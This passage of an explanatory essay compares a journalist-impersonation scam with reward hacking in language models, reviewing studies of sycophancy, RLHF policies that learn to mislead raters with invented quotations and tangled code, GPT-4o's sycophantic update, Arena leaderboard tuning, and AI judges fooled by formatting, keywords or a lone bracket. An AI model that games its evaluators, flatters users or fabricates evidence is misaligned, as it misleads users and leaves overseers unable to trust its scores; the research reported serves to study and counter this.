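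John Travis, who manages the news section of *Science*, told Tom Zeller Jr., editor of the science magazine *Undark*, that his staff and the scientists in the story had dealt with the impostor only by email. Zeller recounts the affair in *Fake Caroline*, published in Columbia Journalism Review. *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked* (Cutts, 2026) reports that one scientist who had known Williams for years was puzzled by the tone of the message sent in her name. *Science* evidently didn't learn of this in time.

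On 24 August the impostor pitched *Nature* a story about mental illness and the sense of what is happening inside one's own body. The pitch was plausible but rambling, and it named no researchers and linked to none of the studies it mentioned. Two experienced editors, one of whom knew Williams personally, still exchanged several rounds of emails with the impostor before becoming suspicious. Brendan Maher, *Nature*'s features editor, then told Williams. She posted warnings on LinkedIn, where an editor at *Science* saw them, and on 16 September *Science* removed the impostor's story, which it had already paid for.

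*Undark* also received a pitch and turned it down. Zeller admits that his magazine hadn't noticed the fraud and that the idea just didn't suit it. In an experiment, this would count as a correct rejection even though the evaluator hadn't detected the fraud.

Columbia Journalism Review says the removed story was accurate, though Cutts reports that two of its quotations came from other writers' articles. A reader who wanted to know about heartbeats was therefore probably not much worse off. *Science* was worse off because it had paid for original reporting by a journalist with a record of getting things right. Williams was worse off too, and wondered how many editors now had her on a list of people to avoid.

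Analysis with the AI detector Pangram suggested that the impostor had relied heavily on AI. Detectors make mistakes, as Wired found, and Cutts considered the public evidence inconclusive.

### What another attempt costs

Many journalists asked why anyone would go to such trouble for a freelance fee, though it may now take less effort than it once did. Cutts writes that *Science* pays about $1 a word, and more to experienced writers.

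Suppose a story pays F dollars, writing it and seeing it through editing costs W dollars' worth of time, and each pitch costs c. If p is the chance that an editor accepts a pitch, then pitching is worthwhile when

p × (F − W) > c

Suppose an impostor earns a fee of $800 per story (the other figures here are invented). If the impostor does everything by hand, a pitch might cost $50 and writing an accepted story $500, so pitching is profitable only if more than one pitch in six succeeds. If AI cuts these costs to $2 and $100, the impostor breaks even at one success in 350 and would still profit if editors rejected 99% of the pitches.

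The impostor doesn't need to know what the editors at *Science* want, and can send out many pitches and write only the story that somebody accepts. This is the best-of-N sampling described earlier, with the editors doing the selecting.

Because AI makes pitches easier to write, people who aren't lying about who they are use it too. Zeller writes that AI-written pitches now flood editors' inboxes, some from well-known journalists and academics. Since 2025 *Undark* has made contributors tick a box to confirm that they have read its ban on AI-generated text, but he says this hasn't helped. With so many pitches, editors have less time for each one, which probably makes a careful fake harder to notice. Maher worries that he now has to mistrust anyone new.

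### The deceivers nobody caught

All these cases are known because something went wrong for the deceiver, or because a hoaxer chose to confess.

| Case | First publication to exposure | Who noticed | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake tan column | About a day | Readers | The author's name and photo |
| Reworked *Manifesto* | About three weeks | The hoaxer told, and a reader spotted it | The famous source |
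| 2020 commentators | About a year | A reporter | Fake photos and biographies |
| Margaux Blanchard | Weeks to months | Editors at Wired and Dispatch | Payment details, a town that didn't exist |
| "Bogus Bylines" | About 15 months | OpenAI | The operators' use of ChatGPT |
| Caroline Williams | About three months | Editors at *Nature* | Odd emails to people who knew her |

Most of the clues lay outside the published articles. If the Williams impostor had stopped after selling the first story, or had used the name of someone nobody at *Nature* knew, that story might still be on the *Science* website.

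Known cases are therefore a biased sample that makes deceivers look clumsier than they are. Suppose that out of 200 planted articles, 100 are crude and 100 are careful, and that people eventually expose 40% of the crude ones and 2% of the careful ones. The public would hear about 40 crude articles and 2 careful ones. Anyone who studied the known cases would conclude that about 95% of planted articles are crude, when the true figure is half.

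The known cases also overrepresent big operations, which are more likely to be exposed. If every article carries an independent 1% risk of exposing the whole scheme, a scheme with one article has a 99% chance of staying secret, but one with 100 articles has a 37% chance. Someone who placed a single column under a false name and then stopped has probably got away with it. Many recent deceptions are missing too, because they will take months to come out.

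OpenAI found the Iranian operation partly because it could examine the requests the operators made to its product. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no such record with an AI company. The operations that AI companies report may therefore reflect who uses their chatbots as much as who is planting articles.

Hoaxers who confess create a different bias, making editors look easier to fool than they are. They want publicity for their successes but have less reason to mention their failures, some of which Lindsay seems to have counted only later. Secret deceivers leave out both their failures and their best successes, so nobody can work out a success rate from the known cases, or say confidently whether an estimate based on them would be too high or too low.

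Something similar must be true of reward hacking, although none of the journalists or investigators here draw the parallel. Developers can list only the tricks they have noticed, because a trick that fools every evaluator is recorded as a good answer.

Bohannon's lichen papers suggest a way around this. He knew every paper he sent was bad, so he could count the journals that failed to catch the flaws without waiting for anyone to expose them. An experimenter could do the same with newspapers by sending columns from invented writers to a random sample of opinion desks and withdrawing any they accepted. In AI training, developers can mix answers they know are wrong into those that human raters or a reward model score, and count how many get a high score. Such a test covers only the kinds of fake the experimenter thought of.

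## Chatbots trained and ranked on human approval

Bohannon's test depended on papers he knew were bad. Companies that train or rank chatbots on ordinary users' reactions usually can't run such a test, since nobody has checked which answers were right.

People may approve a bad answer because they like what it says, are in a hurry, or can't check it. Extra time helps a hurried rater but does little for one who likes being agreed with or can't see the document the answer is about.

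### What raters rewarded

*Sycophancy* means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five chatbots they tested. The chatbots gave warmer feedback on an argument if the user claimed to like it. When users replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could lower a chatbot's accuracy by up to 27%.

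To see whether raters had encouraged this, the team took 15,000 pairs of answers from data that Anthropic had used to train reward models. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and the team used these labels to predict which answer the rater had preferred. The predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs, about the same accuracy as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

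Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of whether raters chose it, although they also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, but training can amplify an effect that small.

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that agreed with them to answers that corrected them. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the false answer higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

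The falsehoods had an unusual advantage in this test. For each misconception, the team generated 4,096 sycophantic answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, but the corrections went through no such selection. The bare corrections also contained no details, so the 95% may reflect a preference for explanation as much as for agreement.

The team then asked crowd-workers to choose between the falsehoods and the explained corrections. The workers mostly preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The mistaken beliefs were somebody else's, so the falsehoods didn't flatter the workers. When they chose wrongly, it was probably because they couldn't check the answers, since the team had barred them from looking anything up.

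Human approval was only one cause of sycophancy. Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often as it went through reinforcement learning, but it was already somewhat sycophantic when that training began. When the team used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

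Sharma's team had instructed a model to write the sycophantic answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined whether standard RLHF would produce misleading answers without anybody asking for them.

The team trained policies on two tasks. In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One version used a reward model fitted to people's judgements of such arguments, and another used a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots. In the programming task, the policy wrote a program to solve a problem. The team had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, people usually tried two or three simple tests on a program, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest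 tests.

Real people then judged output from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which was which. The 35 people who judged the reading answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, and had ten minutes to examine and run each one. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

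| Task | Change in approval | Wrong outputs that raters accepted | Raters' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The policies barely improved at the tasks. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which reproduces the result, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. With the task-specific reward model, the raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing.

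The raters were as careful after the policy was trained as before. They used their full three minutes on the reading task both times, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the policy had become better at defending wrong answers. It had made up evidence before training too, but some of that was irrelevant or nonsensical. Afterwards, it invented plausible quotations full of statistics, and one rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Its wrong programs became more tangled and so harder to read, and they often passed every test the raters thought of.

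Readers were clearly short of time in the reading task. A 5,000-token passage is about 3,700 words, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read. The programmers had more time and could run the code, but they relied on simple tests, and the training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests.

### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the study and found that the policy had received only the first part of each passage. As a result, 86–88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model hadn't received any of the passage, so it could score only how convincing an argument sounded.

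Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model that could fit the full passages, and showed those passages to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of reward hacking. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. But the original pattern of a rising score and falling accuracy didn't return, so the cuts can't fully explain it.

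Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They wrote that cutting long inputs is common outside the richest labs, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long documents either. Many raters do lack the time, but the team had presented their set-up as standard practice, and their paper doesn't mention that inputs were cut or that the passage was withheld.

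The critics didn't repeat the human part of the study or rerun the programming task, where the cuts affected about a third of the problems. The finding that people accepted many more wrong answers from these policies after training therefore still stands. But the experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than it seemed, because a policy that can't see the evidence can't improve its answers much, so persuasion is the main way to raise its score. Neither side in this dispute mentions hoaxes, but "Dog Park" also had to rely mainly on persuasion, since it had no fieldwork to draw on.

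### The ChatGPT update that users liked

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval has misled people in practice, but attribute this to feedback from users rather than from paid raters. OpenAI described such a case after it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

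OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

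A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer three points higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the flattering answer wins when

3w > 1 − w

which means when w is more than 25%. A change that raises w from zero to 15% therefore does no visible harm, and neither does a different change of the same size. Together they raise it to 30%, and the policy starts to learn flattery.

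OpenAI had several chances to notice the model's sycophancy before the release. The model did well on automated tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the update because users had responded well.

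OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over bad behaviour even if users liked the model.

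Bias is the most likely explanation, because the users who tried the update weren't short of time and OpenAI thinks that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Unlike the raters in Sharma's experiment, these users were rating answers that flattered them. Many may also have been unable to check the answers, since people had begun to ask ChatGPT for very personal advice, and someone whose plan is praised won't learn for weeks or months whether it was a good one.

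The trial on users had the same defect as the review at *Sociétés*. OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked and then tested whether users liked it, so the test was unlikely to reveal a weakness that both groups of users shared. The expert testers had different tastes and did notice something. OpenAI published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much more sycophantic the model became or how much the thumbs signal contributed.

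### A chatbot tuned for voters

The website that supplied votes for Wen's general reward model, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, also publishes a ranking of models. Anyone can type in a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that developers use to fit reward models. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

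In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that this put it just behind Google's best model, but that testers then discovered that the version on Arena wasn't the one Meta had released. Meta's announcement, which Simon Willison's *Llama 4* reproduces, did attribute the score to an "experimental chat version", but Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

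The operators also published more than 2,000 of the contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version of Llama 4 gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoji. When the operators tested the standard version, it ranked 32nd, although the differences between neighbouring models were often tiny.

The operators already had a way to adjust for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe adding a term for style to the formula:

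P(A beats B) = σ(a − b + γz)

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference in style between their answers, and γ measures how much voters respond to it. For length, z is the difference in token count divided by the combined token count of both answers. An extra 20 tokens gives a z of 0.33 if the other answer has 20 tokens, but only 0.02 if it has 500. The team made similar adjustments for headings, bold type and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. After adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

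Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added controls for emoji and tone. Very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. They lost even to very negative answers, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

None of this proves that length or cheerfulness wins votes by itself. The operators didn't lengthen answers at random, as the NeurIPS researchers did with their padded reviews, and a long answer may win because it explains more. If so, the adjustment removes some real quality along with the padding. It can also remove too little. Adjusting for length and formatting moved the experimental Llama 4 only from second place to fifth, far above the standard version that Meta released. Either the experimental version was much better, or it pleased voters in ways the adjustment missed. The second explanation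 is probably at least partly right, because the model fell further when the operators took tone and emoji into account.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), published weeks after the Llama 4 release, reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site in the lead-up to that release. Google had tested 10 between January and March. Companies didn't have to publish results for the versions they dropped, so they could pick the one that scored best. This is best-of-N sampling again, applied to whole models instead of single answers.

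The team tried it themselves by entering two pairs of models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine in between.

Arena's *Our response* objected that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise, because their scores were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but a company can benefit from noise by entering many versions. The margins were about 21 points either way, or roughly two standard errors, and the highest of 27 normally distributed scores is also about two standard deviations above the average. A company that entered 27 equally good models and published the highest-scoring one would therefore gain about 21 points, enough to raise its win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 53%.

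Some of the noise may come from voters who don't care which answer wins. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined a different set of human ratings and found that people's scores for identical content spanned the whole scale.

Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and added that it disappears as new votes come in. Arena was right to dismiss a much larger figure in the paper. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Both figures depend on how much the simulated models differ.

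New votes correct for luck, but if one of the 27 versions wins because it is chattier, it will keep winning with new voters. Arena wrote that any sizeable gain must come from "substantial model improvements", which is true only if whatever voters prefer is an improvement. Arena's own work on style gives some reason to doubt that.

The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Arena said that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many as capacity allowed. Singh and colleagues found no private entries from academic labs and concluded that only some companies knew about the option. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which developers can use for training. In their experiment, training on more of this data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test that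 imitates the Arena, but did little to improve its performance on other tasks. Arena pointed out that an AI judge, not people, scores that test. Like Arena, Singh and colleagues had a stake in the dispute, because several of them worked for Cohere, which competes in the ranking.

Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. It didn't agree to publish the scores of the versions that developers dropped, which was the paper's first recommendation. Willison was disappointed that the operators' first replies didn't address this, since a company that can hide its low scores has an incentive to keep testing more versions.

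The voters had little reason to be careful. Wen and colleagues describe people who give this sort of feedback as untrained and anonymous, often spending about a minute on a judgement. The voters chose their own prompts, so some must have known the right answer, but others were asking because they didn't. All three weaknesses probably affected the results, but it's impossible to tell from a vote which of them influenced it.

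### Sycophancy in 2026

Newer measurements suggest that sycophancy is still common and that much of it arises after the initial training on text. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved versions of open models from different stages of training. Models trained only to continue text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did drop answers. When the user suggested a specific alternative, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The further training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so human approval may not account for all of the sycophancy.

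The rates depend on how researchers measure them. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which the bare question "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. It also cites evidence that the rate changes substantially if the user asks a question instead of making a claim. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) complained that researchers had been labeling answers as sycophantic without asking how people perceive them.

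Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, did ask people. They made four assistants from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini by varying its standing instructions. One was told to put accuracy above agreement, one to be gently agreeable, and one to agree almost regardless of the facts. The fourth got no special instructions. They first measured how the assistants behaved, including how many questions each still got right after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a different answer.

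| Assistant | Agreed with the user's opinion | Still accurate under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Told to agree strongly | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Then 200 people discussed political questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the assistants, and 198 others got its feedback on emails they had written. Users found the accurate assistant less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one, which had no special instructions. The two sycophantic assistants scored no better than the ordinary one, which may already have been about as agreeable as users wanted.

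These people weren't rushed, and the political questions had no answer key, so a dislike of being contradicted seems the best explanation. But the users never saw the accuracy test, and they didn't knowingly prefer an assistant that gets facts wrong. The instructions changed the assistant's manner as well as its accuracy, so some users may have objected only to its tone. The accurate assistant also didn't measurably improve the emails they produced in the writing task. Still, a developer who chose among the four assistants by user satisfaction would have dropped the one that was hardest to talk out of a correct answer.

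## Models that exploit reward models and AI judges

During training, developers usually score answers with a reward model or an *AI judge*, a language model instructed to grade them. These systems make some of the mistakes human raters make and some that no human rater would, and a policy can learn to exploit both kinds.

### Summaries that ended in "pls halp"

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) encountered this problem when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They fitted a reward model to people's choices between summaries, then trained a policy against it. A moderate amount of this training worked well. People preferred a fairly small policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries.

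To find out how far they could optimize against the reward model, the team trained a series of policies, each further from the starting model than the last, and asked people to judge the results. Quality rose at first and then fell, while the reward model kept predicting improvement. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

One post was about a landlord who had left a fridge broken for a month. An over-trained policy's summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ends "pls halp". All eight examples in the paper contain three question marks in a row, the word "pls" and the phrase "negatively effecting", whatever the post was about. The summaries still convey the gist of the posts.

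The reward model was trained on ordinary summaries, so its scores for text like this were probably little better than guesses, and training against it produced a style that happened to score highly. Only the reward model had this weakness. An editor, or anyone else who read the summaries, could see that something had gone wrong.

### How quality falls while the score rises

Two years later, Leo Gao and two colleagues at OpenAI measured the decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its score as true quality. They had it pick the better answer in 100,000 pairs and used most of those choices to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked both the proxy's score and the large model's.

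They measured optimisation by how far the policy had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of

log(probability under the new policy / probability under the starting policy)

For example, if every answer the new policy gives is 100 times as likely as it used to be, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. The team used its square root, d, as the distance. For best-of-N sampling, the true quality gained over the starting policy followed

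R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets how fast quality rises at first and β sets how strongly over-optimisation then lowers it. Both values differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data.

Best-of-N is the easier case to follow because its divergence, log N − (N − 1)/N, depends only on N. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.3 (both invented values).

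| Answers to choose from (N) | KL divergence | Distance d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Quality peaks at d = α/2β, which here means choosing from about 43 answers, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, the logarithm in the formula grows slowly, so quality falls more gently and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The proxy score keeps rising in both cases, so a developer who watched only the proxy would think the model was steadily improving. Gao's team proposed the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

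The team linked α and β to different kinds of Goodhart's law. They thought the regressional kind, in which selection picks up error along with quality, mostly lowers α. They attributed β mostly to the extremal kind, in which the policy reaches answers unlike any the proxy learned from, as with "pls halp". Larger proxies had a smaller β. A larger policy started out better and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance. The team compared only two policy sizes.

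These are old models, but the pattern has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

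√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Whichever term is smaller sets the limit. If M does, doubling the gain means raising M to the fourth power, from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. That is far beyond the 300,000 in their largest dataset, so nobody should take the trillion literally, but more data evidently buys only a little more room to optimise.

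Gao's experiment defines true quality as the large reward model's score, so its curves show only how badly the proxy copies that score. If human raters approve a wrong answer because it sounds convincing, as Wen's raters did, the experiment would count that answer as good.

### Flattery, fluff and fog

Over-optimisation curves show how far quality falls, but not which features of the output earn the undeserved reward. Identifying those features requires controlled comparisons, which the famous hoaxes lacked. These comparisons are much easier to run on reward models than on editors.

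In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they made pairs of answers that differed, as nearly as possible, only in that feature. A language model first rewrote an answer to add the feature. The jargon version of an answer about exercise, for instance, contains the words "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Because rewriting can also change other things, such as how polished the prose is, the model then rewrote the altered answer to remove the feature. The team compared the two rewritten versions and did not use the original in the comparison.

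For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the team compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three AI judges. The models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for random choices. The pairs were deliberately difficult because the two answers differed in little except the bait, so 39.4% isn't the error rate on ordinary answers.

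Vagueness and jargon misled the reward models most: they disagreed with people in more than 50% of pairs. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, so the disagreement was only about 15%. The AI judges chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

The team traced some of this to the four reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers used a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. In the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

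A reward model can turn a lean of 54.4% into a consistent preference. If jargon wins slightly more than half the time between otherwise equal answers, the best prediction for every such pair is that jargon wins. The test counted only which answer scored higher, so the difference in score may be tiny, but a policy can still follow a tiny difference if it appears in thousands of answers. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) showed in *Alignment Tampering* that a policy can also influence the preference data developers train it on.

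Newer reward models have different weaknesses from older ones, sometimes opposite ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the top model in a standard ranking. An older model favoured long answers. Several of the newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to remove that bias, penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A hoaxer who padded a text for the older model would need to shorten it for these newer ones.

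All five reward models were biased against expressions of uncertainty, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with one. They were also sycophantic. When Fein's team took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user, the models favoured the user's mistake between 24% and 63% of the time.

Giving the evaluator a checklist doesn't necessarily stop a model from exploiting it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study of rubric-based training in which 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should include. Longer answers met more of these criteria, so the policy's answers grew longer.

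### The run that jumped from 5% to 95%

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accident in which an AI judge was, unexpectedly, no harder to fool when it had the correct answer in front of it.

For a project on teaching models when to decline a question, Jinyan Su compared combinations of rewards in 16 training runs, covering four models and four mixtures of tasks. Each run used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. In one run, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, trained only on HotpotQA, a collection of factual questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer, and the model received a reward of 1 if GPT-4o marked it correct and 0 otherwise.

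The share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct on SimpleQA, a separate set of questions used only for testing, changed little for about 400 steps, then rose from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred more. On HotpotQA it rose from about 30% to 95%. None of the other 15 runs had a similar jump, and a small model doesn't suddenly learn that many facts, especially facts missing from its training questions.

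Su checked whether the answers contained the reference answer or its main words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% correct, but only 6.7% passed Su's check. By Su's calculation, 85% of GPT-4o's passes were undeserved. The check is crude because a correct answer can use different words, but the untrained model scored slightly higher on it than with GPT-4o, which suggests that the check missed few correct answers. Su also had GPT-4o grade the same answers five times, and the results stayed between 32% and 34%, so noise in a single grading doesn't explain the high score.

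Su doesn't explain why this sample gives 31.3% when the training curve reached about 95%, so it is unclear how much the trick raised the score at its peak. Both figures are still far higher than the answers deserved.

The change was in presentation, with longer answers that used headings, bold type and bullet points. On HotpotQA, 55% included a made-up "Key context" section, compared with at most 13% in any other run. To test whether formatting alone could fool the judge, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat the untrained model's answers without changing their content. Their SimpleQA score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and to 20% when GPT-5 did the reformatting.

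Su calls this test the smoking gun, and it does show that GPT-4o rewarded formatting. But formatting accounts for only 12 to 15 of the 26 points that separated the exploiting policy from the untrained model. The invented context may explain some of the rest. If so, it worked like the field observations in "Dog Park", which impressed reviewers who had no way to check them. GPT-4o, however, could have compared the final answer with the reference.

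Su then replaced the long grading instructions with a five-line prompt to check only whether the two answers mean the same thing, and hasn't seen the problem in many more runs since. But the old judge had failed in only one run out of 16, so some of the later success may be luck.

A program that rewrites prompts can learn a judge's tastes, just as a policy can. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes one that repeatedly rewrote an AI agent's instructions and kept the changes that scored well. The judge gave extra credit for certain keywords, and the program ended up telling the agent to open every explanation with boilerplate full of them. Lindsay and Boghossian had tried much the same thing in their first hoaxes, but buzzwords alone didn't impress the editors, and the hoaxes failed.

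### Which weakness a policy finds first

Su's accident doesn't explain why one policy found the trick and 15 others didn't. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) argue that a policy can learn only from tricks it happens to try.

Some AI judges of mathematics accept absurd answers. One judge in their experiments passed a lone curly bracket as correct on 63% of problems, and the words "Thought process:" on 61%. The team took 14 such tricks and calculated what they call the exposure of each:

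exposure = N × p × f

Suppose the policy writes N answers per training step, a fraction p of them use the trick, and the judge accepts a fraction f of those. The policy should then receive N × p × f undeserved rewards per step from the trick.

With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 4% of them and fools the judge 61% of the time is rewarded about 6.2 times. One that appears in 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded only about 2.3 times. (The 61% and 90% come from one of their comparisons, and the 4% and 1% are round numbers.) Training should therefore reinforce the less convincing trick more, because the policy tries it more often.

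That is mostly what happened. Exploitation took hold in 18 of the runs in which the team left every trick available. In all 18, the policy first exploited the trick with the highest exposure, while the trick that fooled the judge most often came first in only 8. In four further runs, the team blocked one trick and predicted which of the others the policy would exploit first. It was right in three. In several runs, a more convincing trick later overtook one that the policy had tried more often.

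A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not reliably predict its resistance to exploitation. The more accurate of two related judges accepted the bracket on 63% of problems, and policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The less accurate judge accepted the bracket on 13% of problems, and policies exploited it in one run out of three.

Policies also learned to cheat only on hard problems. GRPO rewards an answer for outscoring the others in its group. If a policy can solve most problems honestly, a successful trick gains little over the other answers, but if nearly every honest attempt fails, the trick may be the only success in the group. An accepted trick was worth about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. This fits the dispute over Wen's study, in which a policy that saw only part of a passage could gain little except by persuasion.

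The experiment differs greatly from ordinary training. The policy was small and almost never produced any of the tricks on its own (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the team had to introduce them in its earlier training. The experiment may still explain Su's accident if that run happened to produce formatted answers with invented context a little more often than the others, but Su didn't measure this.

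Quinon and Saint-Martin didn't have to find a successful approach by luck, because they had studied Maffesoli's work first. A policy that learns only from its own scores can't study its judge beforehand, and the trick it uses most may simply be the first one that scored well.

### A model that read about its evaluator

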